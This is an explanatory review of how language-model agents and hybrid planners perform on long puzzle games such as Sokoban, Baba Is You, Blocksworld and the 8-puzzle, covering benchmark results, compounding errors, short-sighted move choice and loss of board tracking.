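# Language-model agents and hybrid planners on long puzzle games

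## What makes a puzzle game a test of planning, and which agents are compared?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Puzzle games such as Sokoban have long served as test problems for it because their rules are few and exact, but their levels can be very hard. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer kind of player that reads a description of a level and writes down moves. A hybrid planner pairs a language model with an explicit search algorithm. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Its hybrid planner won levels of four puzzle games that o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, did not win. Models from late 2026 win many games of this kind, so a result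 is hard to interpret without knowing which agent was tested and when.

### States, plans and dead ends

The vocabulary comes from classical planning. A *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next, including the positions of the player and objects and, in some games, the rules in force. An *action* is a single move, such as one step to the left. The *transition function* T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), for any state s and action a. The *goal* is the set of winning states. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and the *horizon* of a level is the number of actions a solution needs. An agent usually has only an estimate of T, called its *world model*, which may be a written program or may be implicit in a neural network.

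*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a proposed plan executable if every action is possible in the state where it would be taken, and valid if the plan also ends in a goal state.

*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) illustrates the scheme with a delivery truck. The states are the possible locations of the packages, the actions are loading, moving and unloading, and the goal is where each package should end up. A truck that drives to the wrong warehouse can usually drive back, but in many puzzle games some moves can't be reversed, and a player can reach a *dead end*, a state from which no plan leads to the goal. The game typically keeps accepting moves and gives no sign that the goal is now unreachable.

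Language models have been poor at noticing such situations. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models fifty planning tasks, ten of them impossible, and the models correctly declared a task impossible in 32 of 360 attempts. None of the four was trained in long reasoning (the stronger two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the result is weak evidence about o1 or its successors.

An invented level shows why order matters. A corridor one square wide leads to the exit, and n poisons, each a different colour, block it one after another. Near the entrance are n crates, one in each of those colours. Stepping on a poison kills the player. Pushing a crate onto the poison of the same colour removes both, but if the colours differ, the crate is lost and the poison stays.

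Because the corridor is narrow, every crate meets the nearest remaining poison. The player can send in n crates in n! orders, and only one of them wins. With six crates, that is one order in 720. If the first poison is red and the player starts with the blue crate, the blue crate is gone. Nothing else can remove the blue poison, so the level is lost after a single push. The player can still clear the red poison afterwards, which looks like progress.

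A player who knows the colour rule can read the winning order off the corridor. The 720 measures how hard the level is to solve by guessing, and the planning it requires is easy. The planning becomes harder if the red crate stands behind the blue one in a cramped room, because the player must then move the blue crate first without pushing it into the corridor or jamming it against a wall.

Horizon, the number of steps in a solution, is only a rough guide to difficulty because few of those steps may involve a choice that matters. If each crate takes ten steps, the six-colour level takes sixty. Four directions allow about 10³⁶ sequences of that length, but only six choices matter. The tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built have shortest solutions of 2 to 63 actions, and they warn that length is a poor proxy for difficulty. Their long plans for a robot carrying balls between rooms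 repeat one simple pattern, while their short block-stacking plans are harder to work out because achieving one subgoal can undo another.

### The four games

Ahmed and colleagues used four deterministic grid games, all of which they could present to a language model as text.

In **Sokoban**, the player pushes crates around a warehouse but can never pull them. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the crates have to go into holes. A crate in a corner is stuck for good, and moving a crate too early can block the player's path to another.

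**Push Boulders.** The player must get through a maze to an exit. Touching ore is fatal, but the player can destroy it by pushing boulders into it. Tsividis and colleagues also made a harder variant where boulders destroy green ore but not silver ore, and the mazes require several boulders. Ahmed and colleagues call the hazards poisons and the boulders boxes, and in some of their levels the player must dissolve the poisons in a certain order.

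*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of rooms with coloured keys, doors, balls and boxes, in which an agent follows written instructions, such as to open a door and then put a red ball next to a green box. The instructions leave out steps, so the agent may have to find a key or move an obstacle first. It can also block its own path, for example by unlocking a door and then dropping the key in the doorway.

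In **Baba Is You**, the rules are word tiles on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the tiles. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version of the game. In one level, the player must break "wall is stop" to get through a wall, form "door is win", and then walk to the door. Ahmed and colleagues took their levels from a fuller version in *Keke AI Competition* (Charity and Togelius, 2022), where a new rule can turn every rock into a flag and some changes are permanent.

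Doing things in the wrong order does more harm in some of these games than in others. In BabyAI, an agent that drops a key in a doorway can pick it up again, so it mostly loses time, though Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) note in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* that the platform limits the number of steps. In Sokoban, a crate stuck in the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. Baba Is You has the same problem because its word tiles can also get stuck. Cloos and colleagues include a level where "wall is stop" sits in a corner and no push can break it, so the player has to give up control of Baba and become the key on the other side of the wall.

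Some dead ends are harder to see than a crate in a corner. Deciding whether an arbitrary Sokoban position can still be won is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves it quickly in every case. Simple checks catch the obvious dead ends, but a player has to look ahead to find the rest.

### Why a lost level is hard to interpret

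An agent might fail the corridor level because it never learned that the colours must match, because it knew this but chose a wrong order, or because it had the right order but lost track of the board and tried to push a crate from a square it had already left. All three failures score zero, but each needs a different remedy.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw almost the same lines under the names knowledge, planning and execution. They argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. To isolate execution, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words is the plan, which leaves only the bookkeeping. It is a clean design, although the state in this task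 is a single number, and a Sokoban player has to keep track of a whole board. (Their "horizon length" is a property of a model, the number of steps at which its chance of a flawless run falls below a set level, usually one half. The horizon of a puzzle level is a property of the level.)

An experimenter can remove much of the learning from a game by stating the rules in the prompt, and most of the planning by supplying the winning order of steps. ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of games, leaves players to discover the rules, so a low score there may come from a failure to learn them.

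*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) distinguishes planning failures that come from a bad or badly ordered set of sub-steps from those that come from a single wrong action under a good plan. If the red crate should go first, starting with the blue crate is a failure of the first kind, and pushing the red crate from the wrong side is a failure of the second. In a game without pulling, the second kind can be just as impossible to undo.

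One way to tell such cases apart is to check every action against the true rules, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did. When their four models had to write a complete plan in advance, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method. Such plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that followed the rules but missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. The check does not show why a model proposed an impossible action. It may have misread a rule or lost track of the state.

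The result also doesn't carry over directly to the puzzle games. In Sokoban, walking into a wall changes nothing, and the moves that make a puzzle unsolvable are legal. A checker that tested only legality would approve every move that leads to a stuck crate.

### The agents

The simplest agent is a language model that outputs the actions itself. It may write the whole plan before the first move, as the o1 agent of Ahmed and colleagues did, or choose one move at a time, observing each result before choosing the next. ReAct, a widely used step-by-step method, has the model write a line of reasoning before each action.

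Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report that their agents did worse when they acted step by step than when they planned in advance. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks at best when it planned in advance and 40% when it acted step by step. Yet they also prove that, given enough steps, acting step by step can be at least as good in their test environment, since an agent can plan everything first and then carry out the plan. The agents could ask for the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The environment ended the attempt at the first impossible action, a harsher rule than Sokoban's, and a more lenient rule would have narrowed the gap. By contrast, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an experiment on data-handling tasks in which planning ahead, with a new plan when needed, was as accurate as step-by-step reasoning and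 used a half to a third as much text.

A more elaborate agent gives the model a memory or tools. The surrounding software, or *harness*, may keep notes from earlier attempts or store the state of the task outside the model's own text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses one such harness, LongHorizon-Harness, which updates its stored state with facts it has checked against the environment. That should help a model that loses track, but it does less for one that cannot find the right order. Adding components also doesn't guarantee better play. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, neither a memory for lessons nor a second model call that criticised each move improved on plain ReAct. A tool for running code is potentially much more powerful, because the model can use it to calculate the result of a move that it would otherwise have to predict.

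In a third design, the model translates the puzzle and a planner solves it. The translation is usually into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. For the corridor, an action might be "push crate c onto poison p", which is allowed only if the two share a colour and p is the nearest poison left, and which makes both disappear. A classical planner such as Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In LLM+P, one of the systems that Tantakoun and colleagues survey, the language model writes the problem file, using examples from the same domain as a guide. The planner's answer is correct for the puzzle as translated, so if the model leaves out the colour condition,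 the plan may break the rules of the original puzzle.

The fourth design has the model write a simulator. TheoryCoder, the hybrid planner of Ahmed and colleagues, asks GPT-4o for a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. This is an executable world model, an estimate of T that a computer can run. A breadth-first search tries out moves inside it, first every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. When the real game behaves differently from the simulation, GPT-4o gets the mismatch and corrects the code. It never picks a move. (TheoryCoder also relies on hand-written PDDL actions, which divide a level into stages for the search.)

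A Python function can express almost any rule, including rules that change during play, which are awkward to write in PDDL. But a planner can analyze and exploit the structure of a PDDL file, whereas a search through a Python function mostly has to try moves and observe the results.

The first two designs are usually called LLM-only and the last two hybrid, but the distinction is not sharp. Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, runs a search algorithm over partial plans, as a hybrid planner does, but has no simulator. The same language model proposes and scores the steps, and nothing checks the steps or scores against the rules. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, it used about 22 times as much text as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

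Code tools also blur the line between language-model agents and hybrid planners. A model that can write and run programs can write a simulator of the puzzle, add a breadth-first search and play the moves it returns, even if nobody built a planner into the harness. Its developer may report the result as a language model's score. For this comparison, however, the agent is a hybrid planner, and its score should not count as evidence that language models can plan such levels unaided. Classifying an agent therefore requires knowing whether it could run code during play and, if so, whether its moves came from a search.

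## How badly did reasoning models do as puzzles grew longer?

From 2024 to early 2026, several groups tested language models on puzzles without code or a search algorithm. Success rates usually fell as the solutions got longer, sometimes to nearly zero, while a classical planner solved some of the same problems in a fraction of a second. But length was rarely the only difference between easy and hard puzzles, and one of the steepest declines was on a puzzle that requires hardly any planning.

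### Baba Is You before reasoning models

The Baba Is AI tests came a few months before o1. Cloos and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten solved examples followed by a picture of each level, and asked for a plan built from three kinds of step: go to an object, make a rule, or break a rule. The models did not have to work out how to walk or push. An answer counted only if it matched the winning plan exactly.

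GPT-4o made no mistakes when it only had to go to the winning object, even with a decoy object and a stray word tile on the board. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did worse when the board also held an irrelevant rule. They did badly on new levels that required both making and breaking a rule when the examples had covered each separately. On the hardest levels, such as the one where the player has to become the key, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20%, GPT-4o 17% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. The standard deviations were 21 to 29 points, so these differences are too small to rank the models.

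The plans for these levels have only about three or four steps, so a long horizon can't explain the failures. It might have added to them if the models had also had to choose every move. Some mistakes were simpler than bad planning, such as referring to objects that were not on the board or saying that something blocked a clear path.

*BABA IS LLM* (van Wetten, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, describes a similar test with smaller models and with text instead of pictures. Van Wetten tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four open models (Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of OLMo) on 14 levels that are easy for people. Van Wetten graded each answer by hand for how well the model read the level, stated the problem, described a solution and turned it into actions on the grid.

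GPT-4o did best overall, but every model had trouble with the last step. GPT-4o's actions often did not match the solution it had just described. In two levels, it proposed breaking the rule that blocks the way, even though that rule is in a place where the player can't break it. The OLMo models often mistook the word tile "win" for the thing they had to reach.

Further training helped Mistral 7B and the smaller OLMo model describe levels but did not clearly improve their solutions. This is weak evidence against training, since only 15 of the roughly 10,800 training examples were solved levels.

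### o1 on Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, researchers at Arizona State University had tested each new generation of language models on the same 600 small Blocksworld problems, part of a collection called PlanBench. A week after the release, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of them. The best model without o1's training, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

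They also used Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that keeps the same underlying problems but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. No earlier model had reached 5% on it. GPT-4 got only 10% even when the prompt included the key for translating it back to ordinary Blocksworld. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the words.

To test longer plans, they added 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. A follow-up the next month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added 55 small Sokoban levels with one to four boxes.

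| Problems | Number | Steps needed | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 600 | 2–16 | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading words | 600 | 2–16 | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings | 600 | 2–16 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | 110 | 20–40 | 23.6% |
| Sokoban | 55 | not given | 12.7% |

Most of the larger Blocksworld problems that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Across the smaller and larger problems, Valmeekam and colleagues report that its performance began to decline at about ten steps. But the number of blocks rises with the number of steps, so a 30-step problem also has a more complicated board to keep track of. o1-preview also seemed to have a limit on how much private reasoning it could write for each problem, which Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge may have lowered its scores.

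The disguised problems have plans no longer than the ordinary ones, yet changing the words lowered o1-preview's score by 45 to 60 percentage points, nearly as much as the move to 20–40 steps did.

Changing the words makes no difference to a classical planner. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the ordinary version and 111 seconds on the random strings. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. The planner had the advantage of receiving each problem in PDDL, so its score doesn't cover translating a puzzle from words or a picture.

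o1-preview was also poor at recognising when no plan existed. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. The model correctly called 27 of them impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. (For the remaining 19 it returned an empty plan with no explanation.) Earlier models had almost never recognised an impossible problem, so this was progress. But with random strings in place of the words, the model identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly gave up on 11.5% of the solvable ones. In a game with dead ends, the first kind of mistake wastes moves on a lost level, and the second abandons a level that the player could still win.

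The follow-up suggests that many of the failed long plans could be repaired. Valmeekam and colleagues connected o1-preview to a program that checked each plan and sent back the errors for another try. Within seven rounds, its score on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from about 24% to 98.2%, and its Sokoban score from 12.7% to 43.6%. Part of that gain may come from having several tries, and the results reflect the model and checker working together. Still, the 98.2% score suggests that o1-preview could produce correct plans of 20 to 40 steps, though it rarely did so on the first attempt. The checker helped the smaller o1-mini much less. Its Sokoban score rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, or one more level out of 55.

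### Long plans that were easy and short ones that were hard

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview on six kinds of planning problem, with only about ten problems of each. o1-preview solved every Blocksworld and tyre-changing problem and 90% of those in which robots carry objects between rooms. It solved none of those in which a robot mixes cocktails, paints a floor or builds towers out of blocks.

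The order of difficulty does not follow the number of actions. One of the tyre problems has nine wheels, and changing each wheel takes around ten actions, from loosening the nut to putting the flat tyre in the boot, so a full plan has nearly a hundred. But every wheel needs the same routine. GPT-4 and o1-mini shortened their (wrong) answers to this problem by saying to repeat the steps for each wheel. If o1-preview did the same, its correct written plan may also have been short.

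In the floor-painting puzzle, robots can't step on a painted tile, so painting in the wrong order can trap them. Nine of GPT-4's ten attempts broke the rules, for example by painting the tile the robot stood on, compared with three of o1-preview's ten. The other seven o1-preview attempts followed the rules but failed to finish the floor. On the cocktail and tower problems, though, all of o1-preview's attempts broke a rule.

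Wang and colleagues conclude that spatial complexity hurt o1 more than the number of different actions available, but they tested so few problems that this is only suggestive. They also found the same dependence on familiar words as in Blocksworld. When random symbols replaced the words for the tools and actions, o1-preview's tyre-changing score fell from 100% to 20%.

### SokoBench: Sokoban in a corridor

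In *SokoBench* (January 2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues tried to measure the effect of puzzle length alone. Ordinary Sokoban levels don't suit this because longer ones usually also have more boxes, walls and ways to get stuck. The researchers therefore reduced the game to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares long in steps of five, and each appears in four orientations, which makes 80 maps.

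The solution to every map is to keep moving in one direction. There are no choices to make and no dead ends.

The models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each received the rules, one solved example and the map as text, and had to write out the whole list of moves. The limit was 32,768 tokens (word fragments), including private reasoning. Each model had 32 attempts at each puzzle length.

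All three models did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell quickly as the corridors grew, and they failed almost completely on long ones. The turning point differed between models, but accuracy generally declined beyond about 25 moves. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy rose again at a length of about 50. Monti and colleagues suspect that this came from memorised examples, but they could not check.

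The models kept working on longer corridors rather than giving up early, and their correct answers used roughly 30 to 50 more tokens for each extra square. On the longest corridors they often hit the token limit, in many cases while repeating the same move or piece of reasoning. Some wrong answers put the player on the goal square, as though the box were not there.

It is debatable how much of this is a failure to plan. The scoring accepts only the exact shortest list of moves, so in a 60-square corridor an answer that is one move off scores the same as a completely wrong one. In an ordinary game of Sokoban, an extra move would do no harm because the box would already be on the goal, so a player could win all 80 levels by holding down one key. The scores measure whether a model can count a long row of identical characters and then write the right number of identical moves.

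Monti and colleagues largely agree. They attribute most errors to counting, describe the corridors as mainly a sanity check, and warn that the results may not carry over to richer puzzles. They justify the test by arguing that a model that loses count in an empty corridor will probably lose track of a real level too. That seems reasonable for an agent that has to write out every move in advance, but one that sees the board after each move would not need to count.

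They then turned GPT-5-mini into a hybrid planner. A person had already written the PDDL domain file for Sokoban, so the model only had to write the problem file for each map. A tool checked that file for errors, and a classical planner searched for a solution. The model got up to three attempts.

The improvement was modest. Accuracy still declined as puzzles grew longer, but more slowly and smoothly than before. The files almost always worked, with only seven syntax errors in 320 runs. But many described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner's solution was correct for the file but left the box short of the goal in the actual puzzle. Vertical corridors were especially difficult, perhaps because each square sits on its own line of text. Monti and colleagues suggest that numbering the rows and columns might help, but they left that for later work.

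They see signs of "inherent architectural limitations" in these results, but the tool test only weakly supports that. It covers one small model, because the others they tried, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could not use the tools reliably. That model also still had to measure the corridor, which it was already failing to do.

### The 8-puzzle

In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a 3-by-3 frame with one empty space, and the player chooses which tile to slide at each move to put them in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. The player can reverse any slide, so the puzzle has no dead ends.

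In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random positions to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They barred code so that the models could not simply write a search program.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules. It solved 22% with three worked examples, and 30% (15 puzzles) when the examples demonstrated a simple search procedure, the best first-attempt result of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, with the rules-only prompt, and Llama solved none. Both failed mainly because they tried to slide tiles that were not next to the space. GPT-5-mini got worse with the longer prompts and often declined to answer or asked for clarification.

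Retries helped models solve more puzzles, but the solutions were slow and inefficient. After a failure, a model could try up to three more times from the last good position. When GPT-5-Thinking was also told what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed, its total rose to 34 of the 50 puzzles. On average, each of those 34 took 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

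In the last test, the software took over deciding which moves were legal. At each turn it showed the model the board, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked for the best next move. No model solved any puzzle. Returning to an earlier position ended all 50 of GPT-5-Thinking's runs, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of Llama's. GPT-5-mini instead reached the 50-move limit in 68% of its runs. It averaged nearly 47 legal moves but got only about six steps closer to the goal, by a simple measure of the tiles' distance from their places.

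Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. But the software made planning harder by starting each request fresh and including only the most recent move. A model therefore had no way of knowing that it had seen a position five moves earlier. The first repeated position also ended the run, although repeating a position in the 8-puzzle only wastes time. A fairer test would have shown the model its full history. The result fits with what Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found, which is that models did worse one step at a time than when they wrote the whole plan in advance.

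The effect of length is less clear here than in Blocksworld. Schepanowski and Ling divided the puzzles into five groups by the length of the shortest solution. All the models struggled with the group with the longest solutions, but success did not fall steadily as solutions got longer. With the search examples, GPT-5-Thinking did as well on two of the middle groups as on a shorter one. Each group has only ten puzzles, so a single lucky solution changes a score by ten percentage points, and a gradual decline would be hard to see.

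### Why 25 moves is not a general limit

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models can plan more than 25 or 30 moves ahead, which is further than the Blocksworld and SokoBench results suggest. They tested the models without tools on 360 new problems, written as PDDL files. The problems are of eight kinds, based on those in an international competition for planning programs. Many are far harder than the ones o1-preview faced, and the largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks.

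GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 problems. LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solved 204 with 30 minutes for each problem, and the best planner solved 234. A newer language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245. Several of the language models' correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. GPT-4.1, which lacks GPT-5's training in long reasoning, solved only 20 problems.

These results are close in time to SokoBench's, in which GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, lost count in corridors a few dozen squares long. The two sets of results differ in model size and in format. A PDDL file gives every location its own name, so the model doesn't have to count a row of identical characters. Repetition also matters. Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models did best on problems with repetitive patterns of action, and the 1,729-step plan was for an elevator that picks up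 and delivers passengers. In Blocksworld, Gemini's models often put every block on the table and built the stacks from scratch, which makes the plan long but easy.

Newer models also depend less on familiar words, though the improvement is uneven. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5 went from solving 205 problems to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only fell from 245 to 231. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) includes a test on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview had scored 52.8%. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% across the four sets on its own, and adding a planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the planner. Newer models have since overtaken most of those in this section, so the scores here mostly show how models performed at the time.

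Sokoban was harder than most of the puzzles, and even the best planner solved only 22 of the 45 problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15. When the names in the problems were replaced with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the game from its structure, so it may have drawn on Sokoban levels from its training.

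## Why does a language model lose its way in a long plan?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for failures like these. Small errors may add up over many steps. The model may choose moves that look good only in the short term. It may lose track of the board, or it may have the right plan but make mistakes carrying it out. Several causes can contribute to the same lost level, so experimenters have tried to separate their effects.

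### Small errors add up

If a model gets each step of a plan right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the plan, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Chance of getting one step right | 25 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the longest plan a model can complete with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At high accuracy, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete plans about ten times as long. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the length of plan that a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

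The formula breaks down in their running-total experiment because the error rate wasn't constant and the errors weren't independent. Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and its accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text alone lowers accuracy. When they planted wrong answers in the record, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they planted more. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a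 text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. With private reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. One possible reason is that their training rewards success at a task, while ordinary training rewards imitating text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. Deleting the history also helped the models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. In a puzzle game, however, deleting the reasoning may also delete the plan.

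Self-conditioning between turns is therefore a poor explanation for the failures of o1 and its successors. These models can also complete long computations in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. This task is easier than a puzzle, though, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while each move in Sokoban depends on the board position after the previous move.

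The formula also assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, which is true only in some games. In the 8-puzzle, a player who sees the board can slide a tile back. In the corridor with six coloured crates, most of the sixty moves are harmless, but a wrong choice at any of the six crates is fatal, so a realistic n for that level is closer to six than to sixty.

Software around the model can also stop errors from adding up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. The system uses a separate model call for each move, repeats the call until one answer leads by a set number of votes, and discards responses that show signs of error. It solved the 20-disk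 puzzle without a wrong move.

A short calculation shows why voting on each step is so effective. Suppose a single call is right 99% of the time, the calls err independently, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the wrong one wins about once in a million steps, which gives a run of about a million steps roughly a one-in-three chance of being perfect. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. But errors aren't always independent. If the model misunderstands a rule, every vote repeats the same mistake, and requiring a larger lead doesn't help. The timing of the vote also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers to a long task helped only slightly; by then, each answer has had a thousand chances to go wrong.

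### Choosing the move that looks best now

The formula treats every step alike, but an early step often matters more than a late one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language-model agents go wrong near the start because they pick whichever action looks best at that moment. A player in the corridor who pushes the nearest crate first, whatever its colour, makes this kind of mistake.

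They tested the idea on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which an agent starts at something the question mentions and follows links to the answer. Every question came with a piece of the graph that contained at least one correct route. They kept the language model and the rest of the agent the same and compared four ways of choosing a link:

- *Single step* takes the link with the best immediate score.
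- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial routes with the best total score so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates two steps for each option before it chooses.
- *FLARE*, their own method, simulates 16 possible futures up to three steps deep and has the language model score each future as a whole. It credits those scores to the first action of each future, takes the best action, and then starts again from the new position.

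Three measurements describe how a run goes wrong. A *trap* is an opening action that scores well immediately but puts the answer out of reach or much further away, when a better action was available. The *first error* is the step at which the agent leaves every shortest route to the answer. *Recovery* is the share of runs that still reach the answer after the first error.

| Measurement | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
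|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that fall into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Runs that recover after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Considering more routes did not help the agent avoid traps, and it fell into them more often with beam search than with the single-step method. Simulating the consequences did help. When Wang and colleagues forced the agent's first move, the methods performed about equally well after a correct move and all failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the opening choice caused much of the difference between the methods.

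They also prove that there is no limit to how much reward this weakness can lose. For example, one of two actions may have the higher immediate score but lead nowhere, while the other leads to a large reward one step later. An agent that chooses by immediate score gets nothing, however large the reward is. A beam search that keeps B routes fails in the same way if there are B + 1 attractive dead ends. Looking one step ahead solves this particular problem, but an agent that looks k steps ahead fails when the reward is k + 1 steps away. In Sokoban, a misplaced crate may cause no trouble until the player needs to get past it thirty moves later, so a shallow search can miss the danger.

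The proofs apply to an agent that scores actions without considering their later consequences. If a model's scores correctly predicted which positions can still be won, it would play perfectly by taking the best-scoring action each time. A chess master who sees the right move at a glance also chooses one step at a time. The proofs therefore do not show how far a trained model's scores already account for later consequences.

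The experiments also don't settle the matter for reasoning models, which can compare several futures in their private reasoning before they act. The graph experiments used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o models, and two of the three question sets mostly need four links or fewer, so the horizons are short for a puzzle game. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Wang and colleagues did test an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts. It succeeded on 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for FLARE and 61.3% for plain ReAct. Looking ahead clearly helps, but here the trained agent did nearly as well as FLARE without an outside search.

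### Losing track of the board

To look ahead, an agent must be able to work out what the board will look like after moves it has not yet made. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a clear failure by Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. Its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3, and it kept listing invalid moves for another forty steps. At move 63, the minimum for six disks, its output marked the puzzle as solved, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

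A list of moves doesn't show whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the board. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write the new state after every move, so that a checker can tell these errors apart. In one version of its test, each request contains only the current state and asks for one move and the resulting state, which keeps earlier mistakes out of the prompt.

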